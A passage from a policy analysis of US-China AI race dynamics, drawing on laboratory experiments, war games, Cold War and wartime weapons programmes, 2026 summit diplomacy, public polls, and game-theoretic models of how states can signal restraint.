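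A rival's last move was the clearest influence on a player's choice. Depending on the version of the analysis, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This would raise an even chance to about 65 to 70 per cent. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. Both patterns fit the idea that players are conditional cooperators, who match what a rival does, better than the idea that reckless people cause races.

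Another analysis accounted for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result could have been due to chance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore have been two players settling into the same habits.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. In one version of the main analysis the effect of race position only just reached the usual standard of significance (p = 0.048), and in another it did not (p = 0.113). It also applied to players when both sides had just been safe. After other combinations of moves, the same set of estimates gives different results. This table shows how being one full step further ahead would change a player's chance of being unsafe if it would otherwise be 50 per cent:

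| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Chance of being unsafe when one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

Players who had just chosen the unsafe option were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. This may be because players who often chose it had got ahead by doing so. The researchers did not assign leads or deficits at random, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

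Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, the model's players are almost always unsafe at low and medium risk and almost always safe at high risk. The real players were unsafe more than half the time at every level of risk, and the model matched them closely only when the researchers made success matter little and added a lot of random behaviour. The close fit is therefore weak support for the model's explanation of why people were unsafe.

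A larger difference from an AI race is that each player risked only their own winnings, so the winner's accident did not hurt the loser, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm both countries. Coming second was therefore less frightening than it would be for a state that expected its rival's system to threaten it too. Governments might also respond more strongly to the level of danger than people playing for a few pounds.

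### Role-playing the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising run between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, representing the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, the teams decide what research to fund and take up to two other actions, such as regulating, spying or moving troops. They can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

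Races between companies almost always developed when research was public. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop such AI jointly, and when the facilitator asked each team in private whether it was keeping to the agreement, usually at least one admitted it was not. No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. The games that ended well generally involved coordination between states, and some included a pause before the most advanced systems.

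Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a state falling behind would be less likely to attack if it already had a guarantee of independence. This fits the theory that fear of subordination makes conditional cooperators race. The facilitators also noticed that a military build-up seemed less destabilising than a cyber build-up, perhaps because teams could see only the military one.

These games are weak evidence of what real governments would do. Three of the paper's four authors designed the game, ran it and judged the results of players' actions, and the findings are their own recollections. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper mostly uses words such as "usually" and "common" to describe how often something happened, so readers cannot tell whether a pattern held in 60 or 95 per cent of games.

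The rules also encouraged the behaviour that the facilitators observed. They had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. Teams had victory conditions, and many participants already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. The game's ending may matter just as much, because a team that cheats on the final turn has no later relationship to lose. The many betrayals near the end are therefore weak evidence of how governments would act if they expected to deal with each other for decades, though they may be better evidence for governments that expect one final sprint to a decisive advantage.

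Such exercises are more useful for identifying what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. For example, they can show that a plan for an agreement overlooks the losing side's temptation to attack, but not how likely that side is to attack.

### The American bomb and the feared German one

Real governments have also had to guess at a rival's progress, with far more at stake than players in an experiment. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that splitting uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. American and British scientists knew how good their German colleagues were and feared that Germany had a head start.

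The German army concluded early in 1942 that an atomic bomb would not be ready soon enough to affect the war. Germany kept only a modest research programme, which never produced a working reactor. The United States set up what became the Manhattan Project that summer.

The German scientists made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rivals. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them in a country house and secretly recording their conversations. Several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because they had assumed they were ahead. The United States, which had feared it was behind, built a bomb, while Germany, whose scientists felt secure, did not. This fits the idea that fear of falling behind makes states race, but Germany also had fewer resources to spare and was being bombed.

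Late in 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the United States had spent heavily, was still fighting Japan and was looking ahead to its relations with the Soviet Union.

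Fear of Germany, which was not really racing, helps to explain why the American bomb programme began, but not why it continued. It is also doubtful that the two countries were in a Stag Hunt, because a government in the middle of a world war might well have wanted the bomb even if it knew that its enemy had no chance of building one. Einstein later regretted the bomb, but his regret is not evidence of the government's preferences.

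### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Over the following year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev's boasts supported these estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election, although the United States actually had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

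Views of the Soviet missile force differed within the United States, partly because of domestic interests. The air force, which stood to gain most from a larger missile programme, produced higher estimates than the army and navy. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he could not reveal them without admitting to the flights. The opposition party had good reason to press the issue. A model that treats each country as a single decision-maker leaves out these motives, any of which can turn honest uncertainty about a rival into an overestimate.

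Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961, and that October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces were much stronger. The United States still continued its build-up. The Soviet Union, whose bluff had failed, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba the next year. Historians attribute this partly to its weakness in long-range missiles and partly to a wish to protect its ally. It then expanded its intercontinental force until it overtook the American one around 1970. The disclosure may have reassured the United States, but it also made Soviet weakness public.

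Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the United States had not known how many missiles the Soviet Union would build and had planned for the larger possibilities. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed such a large arsenal. This is unusually direct evidence that uncertainty enlarged an arms race, though McNamara had an interest in showing that his decisions had been reasonable at the time.

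### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

In the case of biological weapons, the United States held back and the Soviet Union exploited its restraint. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for administering the treaty, had already begun to expand its programme, using a network of civilian research institutes as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

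Western governments had warnings about the Soviet biological weapons programme but no proof. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

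The Soviet Union may not have been a committed racer, since at least some of the people involved seem to have thought that they were matching an American programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian network, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. His account may be self-serving, and we cannot tell from it what the Soviet leadership believed. If it is right, though, the United States gave up its weapons without convincing some of the people running the Soviet programme, and a state acting out of fear again behaved as an aggressive one would have.

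The United States did not restart its offensive biological weapons programme, even after Sverdlovsk. It could hold back because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its planners had judged biological weapons to be of limited military use. In the models' terms, it stood to lose little by being the only side to hold back, so it needed little trust in the other side. Governments that expect AI to bring a decisive advantage see a much greater loss from holding back alone, so this case does not show that they could withstand being deceived in the same way.

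### What three cases cannot establish

These cases show that governments have raced against rivals they overestimated and have trusted a rival that cheated. They don't show how often either happens, because they are famous examples rather than a random sample. Other cases would have shown governments underestimating their rivals. In 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, which had been too high during the missile gap, were then too low for much of the 1960s.

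The cases also cannot show what would have happened if the governments had known the truth, since war, domestic politics and the ambitions of the armed forces encouraged them to arm, as fear did. Historians usually learn what a rival believed only from archives, defectors and memoirs, and those exist mainly for programmes that became large or scandalous. A fair test would also need to include weapons that two governments each considered and quietly decided not to pursue, but these left much less evidence.

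## What the United States and China have said and done

The available evidence on whether the United States and China would hold back together on AI is what the two governments say, sign and restrict, since their archives are not yet open. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of accidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They announced no agreement to develop AI more slowly.

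### From Beijing to Washington

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At the same meeting Xi criticised American export controls on advanced chips, which Biden's team wanted the next administration to keep.

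Little more cooperation on AI followed until Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the leaders had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a narrower aim, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Two governments could want such a protocol even if both meant to race, since neither gains when criminals obtain a powerful model.

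Both governments said the summit had brought "strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". But Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts and found that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

The two countries first held the new dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it as part of those talks, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who were also negotiating over tariffs, led the two sides. This makes their attendance harder to interpret, because a government might attend a session on AI only to protect a trade truce.

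Xi then visited Washington, where the leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue by November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not just systems far beyond human ability, because he thinks "artificial" makes AI sound fake.

As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. He put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said he did not want to share technology while the United States was leading.

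The governments left most of the incident channel undefined. The Greek trade publication InfoCom, in *US and China agree on a communication channel for AI incidents* (2026), reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to report to the other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had already breached a government health data portal.

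China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, but that China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### New chip limits and the Shenzhen meeting

Speaking about the dialogue at a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said that the countries would keep competing and that nobody should have illusions about their differences, as the Hong Kong news service ET Net reported in *US and China set up new AI dialogue mechanism* (2026).

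Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips with an interim rule that increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. A company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to use them remotely by renting them in a foreign data centre. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury therefore helped to write restrictions on China's AI industry while also leading the AI dialogue with China.

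The rule may reflect a quarrel in Washington as much as a settled strategy. A spying scandal involving the head of the chip maker Nvidia had just drawn attention to a split in Trump's cabinet between Bessent, who was more hawkish, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling chips to China. One economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought this split was driving the new controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

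Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted by Rediff (2026). The next day Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a single armed drone, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

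Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race and that the agreement on military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that he called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Trump went further than Bessent. At a press conference on 20 November he said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but adds that he gave no details. The change followed technology outages in the United States and midterm elections in which voters of both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Trump also told Fox News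 that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He said "whoever wins SI wins" that same week, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *China-US AI dialogue takes the stage* that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the limits on remote computing, the chip controls and American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups broke with what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. On the same day Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied that the United States was pursuing the "strangulation of China"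 but insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### What the American actions reveal

An action is evidence of a state's type only if some types would be more likely to take it than others. Besides the committed racer and the conditional cooperator, it helps to consider a leader guarding its lead, meaning a government that would accept joint limits only if they kept it ahead. All three had reasons to do what the United States did in 2026:

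| Action | Committed racer | Conditional cooperator | Leader guarding its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to an incident channel | An accident mistaken for an attack could start a war | The same, and talks might build trust | The same, and the channel costs it none of its lead |
| Refuse to put on brakes | Wants to race anyway | Expects China to race | Doubts that limits would keep it ahead |
| Restrict chips | Slows its rival | Insures itself against a rival it distrusts | Widens the gap |
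| Agree on human control of military decisions | Can still develop AI as fast as it likes | Wants to reduce a shared danger | Gives up no capability |

The incident channel and the military understanding are therefore weak evidence that the two states want restraint. States that both intend to race could still agree to such measures, because they reduce the damage a race might do without limiting the race itself.

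A channel could even make restraint slightly harder. In the example with states A and B, where a state that falls behind loses 8 units, A needed to be 36 per cent confident that B would hold back. If the channel made a mutual race 1 unit less harmful and changed nothing else, A would need to be 43 per cent confident. If it also made the outcome in which only B raced 1 unit less harmful to A, the threshold would stay at 36 per cent. A channel that prevented a war would be worth having in either case.

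Trump's refusal to slow down is more informative because he claimed a comfortable lead when he made it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader has less reason than its rival to refuse a joint pause. A government that believes it is well ahead and still rejects a joint pause must either see little danger or doubt that its rival would comply. We can't tell from Trump's remark which applies. He was also speaking to American reporters, not answering a formal Chinese offer, so he may have been rejecting only a unilateral slowdown.

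The chip controls are also ambiguous because a government might impose them either to buy time for safety work or only to win. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader can be more careful without losing the race when its lead is larger, so a government worried about accidents would have a reason to restrict chips. To tell which motive the United States has, we would need to see whether it used the extra time to slow down, or offered to relax the controls in return for limits it could check.

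Some invented numbers show how little an observer can learn from such evidence. Suppose that the observer begins with an even chance that the United States is a conditional cooperator and not a committed racer, and assumes these probabilities:

| Action | Chance that a committed racer would do it | Chance that a conditional cooperator would do it | Chance that the state is a conditional cooperator, after each action in turn |
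|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to an incident channel | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| Refuse to put on brakes | 90% | 60% | 42% |
| Restrict chips | 90% | 75% | 38% |

The observer becomes more suspicious but is far from certain. Even this probably overstates the change, because it treats the actions as independent. A conditional cooperator that distrusted China enough to refuse to slow down would probably restrict chips as well, so the second action would add little evidence to the first.

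### What the Chinese actions reveal

Xi's call for human control may be sincere, but China would have a reason to make it even if it planned to race. By Trump's account China is behind, and anything that slows the leader helps a state that is behind catch up.

Accepting binding limits on both countries would be much stronger evidence than China's appeal to the United Nations, because a country that is behind gives up its chance of overtaking if it stops. The appeal does not slow China's AI development, and it is attractive to the many countries that would have no say in a deal between Washington and Beijing.

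China's chip purchases fit several explanations too. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a licence, because China wanted to build up its own industry. A committed racer would want chips that no rival could cut off, but so would a government that wanted only a secure supply for its factories and hospitals, particularly after several years of American export controls.

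Each side has also read the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Trump said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was winning. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators had said in July that the Trump administration sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government cannot reassure its rival just by proposing restraint if the rival takes every such proposal as a trick by the losing side.

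### Is China racing towards AGI?

The American case for speed assumes that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could cause one.

Chinese policy documents give him some support. The 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is ambitious but does not require AGI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, which officials could achieve with systems far short of AGI.

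In an important but ambiguously worded statement in April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render this as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second term would cover today's chatbots. In the same sentence, the Politburo called for attention to preventing risks.

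Others think this understates China's ambitions. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) that Chinese institutions are pursuing general AI by several routes, including systems modelled on the brain and systems that learn through a physical body. An observer who looked only for large language models could miss much of this work. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also describe AGI as their goal, though the government may not share it.

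Both sides can be partly right, because wanting to lead in AI, wanting AGI and wanting to reach AGI first to dominate a rival are three different aims. The documents are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, and the research programmes suggest that at least some Chinese institutions want AGI. Neither establishes that China wants to reach AGI first to dominate a rival, which is the aim that would make it a committed racer in a contest for a decisive strategic advantage. A government with that aim would have good reason not to publish it.

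China's preferences are also hard to separate from its capabilities. It may be concentrating on applications because it cannot get enough advanced chips and has no better option. Its behaviour under the export controls therefore does not show whether the government would keep its present priorities or join the race at once if Chinese factories began to produce such chips in quantity.

We can't infer American preferences from the speed of American AI development without knowing what American leaders believe about China. If they believe that China is racing, even a conditional cooperator in Washington would race. If they believe that China is concentrating on applications and would hold back from AGI, a decision to race anyway would suggest that they want the lead for its own sake. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China but American leaders disagree with him, the United States could be racing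 out of fear of a rival that isn't racing.

### What people in the two countries want

In surveys, Americans are more cautious about AI than their government is. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership, surveyed about 3,100 American adults in the spring of 2025. When asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules.

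The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The wording may have raised the first figure, since few people will say they want something dangerous before it is shown to be safe.

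People in China are more enthusiastic about AI in general than people in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of adults in 32 countries, 83 per cent of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population. The question was about ordinary products, so someone could agree and still fear superintelligence.

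Some evidence suggests that enthusiasm for AI and support for controls go together in China. When the computer scientist Zeng Yi and colleagues surveyed several hundred people there in 2023, about nine in ten supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large AI model used to provide services. The sample was small and limited to people willing to answer questions about a new technology, and respondents may have been reluctant to disagree with the government, which supports regulation.

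None of these surveys asked people what they would want if they knew the other country was holding back, or knew it was racing. Two Americans could both tell Gallup that they prefer safety rules to speed, but one might be a conditional cooperator who would drop the rules on learning that China had none, while the other might keep them whatever China did.

Public opinion affects policy only if leaders have to respond to it. After the midterm elections, Trump announced guardrails but also promised to keep pushing for more data centres. Chinese leaders face no such elections, though they have to worry about unrest if AI puts many people out of work.

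### Which preferences remain possible

We can be fairly confident that the United States does not have the preferences of Harmony, in which a state wants to hold back whatever its rival does. A government with those preferences would not have promised to stay ahead and refused to slow down while claiming a long lead.

If the United States is a conditional cooperator, it does not yet trust China enough to hold back itself. With state A's payoffs, American leaders would have to see less than a 36 per cent chance that China would hold back. With state B's, they could be 95 per cent confident of Chinese restraint and still race.

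Chicken looks unlikely if Trump means what he says. In Chicken, a government gives way to a determined rival because it would rather fall behind than have both sides race. Someone who believes that "whoever wins SI wins" is unlikely to have that preference.

That leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and the Stag Hunt, and nothing the United States did in 2026 clearly distinguishes them. The belief that the winner takes everything fits all three, because falling behind is very bad in each. In the first two, American leaders would still want to race against a China that they knew was holding back, but in a Stag Hunt they would not. Neither Trump nor Bessent has said whether he would. The promised guardrails would be evidence against Deadlock if they turned out to limit development, since a government that prefers the race has no reason to accept real limits. But it might accept limits that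 it planned to evade, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

The range of possible rankings is wider for China. If it is racing as fast as its chips allow, it could have any of the same three rankings. If it has chosen to concentrate on applications, it may be a conditional cooperator, or it may doubt that AGI is close enough to be worth a race. In that case, its restraint could end as soon as it changed its mind.

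The United States may also not have a single preference. Bessent and Lutnick want different chip policies, and disagreements within the administration have slowed work on an agreement with China to prevent military accidents. The Straits Times reported that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble between their countries while the two of them were in charge. But the Congress that meets in January may press for tighter chip controls. Trump has two years left in office, so even if Xi knew exactly what Trump wanted, he would still have to guess what the next president will want.

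## How a state can show that it wants restraint

A government that wants restraint can begin by saying so. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it binds nobody and the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Trump's promise of joint guardrails and Xi's appeal for human control of AI are cheap talk so far, and so is a treaty that nobody can enforce. A government that planned to race could make the same promises, but cheap talk can still prevent many races even when governments committed to racing lie.

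### How cheap talk can stop a spiral

In the second half of their 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström let each state make a nonbinding announcement, either "Dove" or "Hawk", before it chooses whether to race.

Suppose that reluctant states said Dove and keener ones said Hawk. A keen state would then be warning its rival, so it would do better to say Dove too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if states did sort themselves in this way, both would race whatever they had said. They find a less obvious pattern that works:

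| How willing the state is to race | What it says | If its rival says Dove | If its rival says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most willing, including every committed racer | Dove | Races | Races |
| Fairly willing | Hawk | Races | Holds back |
| Least willing | Dove | Holds back | Races |

Committed racers imitate peaceful states. They will race anyway and only want their rivals to hold back, which is more likely if they say Dove. The states least willing to race also say Dove, because saying Hawk would put them in a race with almost everyone. The messages help only because states that are fairly willing to race identify themselves by saying Hawk. They do so because a state that says Hawk always ends up making the same choice as its rival, so it never holds back alone. If both states say Hawk, each learns that the other is not a committed racer, and both hold back.

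A spiral spreads from states that are already racing to states that are nearly as ready to race. Here the nearly ready states have called themselves Hawks, so none remain among the Doves, and fear cannot draw the more reluctant Doves into the race.

The earlier example shows the effect. A state loses 10 by holding back alone, costs of racing are spread evenly from 0 to 9, and 1 per cent of types are committed racers. Without messages, every type raced. With them, Baliga and Sjöström's equations put the Hawks between costs of 1.73 and 2.09. A state that hears Dove then sees a 20 per cent chance that the speaker will race. This is enough to frighten types with costs of up to 2.07, but no Dove has a cost between 1.73 and 2.09, so the fear stops there. The results for pairs of states are:

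| Share of committed racers | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 15% | 3% |

If 10 per cent of types are committed racers, the equations have no solution and this pattern of messages cannot arise.

Even in the better cases, some states hold back and then find that their rival lied. Baliga and Sjöström show that no exchange of cheap talk can prevent this, because a committed racer will never reveal itself. Most of the liars in the example are conditional cooperators who do not trust their rivals enough.

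The arrangement is also fragile. A state with a cost of 1.9 expects to lose 1.824 if it says Hawk and 1.831 if it says Dove and races. This difference is so small that a slight political penalty for sounding aggressive would lead it to say Dove instead. Governments could also ignore all messages, since that is an equilibrium too. And cheap talk is useless if both sides have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, or if the danger comes from false alarms rather than doubt about what the other side wants.

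Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three strategies with historical cases. In 1912 Britain sincerely sought to avoid a race in battleships, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his navy to 35 per cent of Britain's, without meaning to keep his word. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached arms control agreements with it. These cases were chosen to fit the theory, but they are a useful warning against assuming that a state that talks tough is committed to racing, because a committed racer has more reason to sound peaceful.

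### Reassurance in steps

A rival needs a *costly signal* to tell an honest state from a liar. This is an act that a state wanting restraint would take, but that a state planning to exploit trust would lose too much by taking. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) presents a theory of how states can use such signals. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

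A state can show that it wants restraint by cooperating on something smaller before it cooperates on what matters most. The first step must be large enough that a hostile state would rather cheat at once than wait for a bigger gain, but small enough that a peaceful state can survive being cheated.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned this theory into a laboratory game with two rounds. If both players cooperate in the second round, a peaceful player earns $1 and a hostile player earns $0.67. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns $0.67 if peaceful and $1 if hostile, and the other player gets nothing. If both defect, each earns $0.33. The first round is the same game with every payoff multiplied by a factor that represents the size of the first step.

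If the factor is 1, a hostile player gives up $0.33 by cooperating in the first round. In return, it can exploit a trusting opponent in the second and earn $0.67 more than it otherwise would, but only if the opponent is peaceful. If *t* is the chance that the opponent is peaceful, pretending stops paying once the factor is above 2*t*. A peaceful player will risk the first step as long as the factor is below 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*). When *t* is below 50 per cent, these conditions give the following range, with each step as a share of the final stake:

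| Chance that the other side is peaceful | Smallest step that deters a pretender | Largest step that a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 200% |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 1% | 2.00% | 2.04% |

In a 2005 book, Kydd claimed that peaceful states can always find a suitable set of signals, however little they trust each other. The table supports this, since every row has a step of the right size. But two governments that trust each other very little would have to choose the size of the step almost exactly, and neither can measure how much the other trusts it or wants the prize.

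Yoder and Haynes tried the game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. As the theory predicts, pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate when the first step was of medium size. Of the players who cooperated in the first round, fewer than 60 per cent were peaceful when the first step was 20 per cent of the final stake, compared with nearly 85 per cent when it was twice the final stake. But when players began with a one-third chance that their opponent was peaceful, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after medium-sized steps. The researchers had chosen conditions to favour cooperation, so these failures count against Kydd's optimism.

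Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. American officials were unimpressed, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and so gave up little by stopping. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, while one that wanted peace could spare them because it still had nuclear weapons. The signal was not perfectly clear, though, because the failing Soviet economy gave Gorbachev another reason to cut his army.

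For AI, publishing the results of a few safety tests is probably too small a step, because a state that meant to race could do it without slowing down. Ending all work on advanced systems may be too large. A pause of a few months in training the largest systems might lie in between, if the rival could verify it. But the right size depends on the final prize. If that prize is a decisive strategic advantage and each side sees a one-third chance that the other is peaceful, the first step would have to be worth two-thirds as much as the advantage, and it is hard to think of a pause that would be worth that much.

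### Why paying in advance does not work

Suppose a state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival will attack first unless the state reassures it. Each side would lose 10 in a war. Dominating the rival is worth 990 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Being trusted is therefore worth 10 to a restrained leader, which avoids the war, and 1,000 to an aggressive leader, which avoids the war and then dominates its rival.

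To distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one, a signal must require the sender to give up more than an aggressive state gains by being trusted, but no more than a restrained state gains. Nothing the leader gives up in advance can meet both conditions, because an aggressive leader gains 1,000 by being trusted and a restrained leader gains 10. Giving up 500 would even be a sign of aggression, since a restrained leader would rather fight the war than give up that much.

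A penalty for breaking the promise can meet both conditions, because a restrained leader never expects to incur it. If the penalty is above 1,000, an aggressive leader would be worse off dominating its rival than fighting the war it wanted to avoid.

Even so, such a penalty may not reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader can also make the promise and keep it, which is better than a war. The rival is then safe but doesn't know which type it faces. The penalty reveals the leader's type only if an aggressive leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up and threaten it.

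In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest prove general versions of these results for the United States. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another state's survival even with AI powerful enough to do so. This promise about using AI differs from holding back, which limits its development. But the two are connected, because a state has less to fear from falling behind if it does not expect the winner to subjugate it. In the example with states A and B, when the loss from falling behind drops from 8 to 6, A becomes far more willing to hold back, but B's trust threshold falls only from 96 to 94 per cent, because B sees so little danger in its own programme.

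### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest sort signals by when a state pays for them and whether keeping its word saves it the cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the same four categories and gives examples from AI:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | Example from CSET |
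|---|---|---|---|
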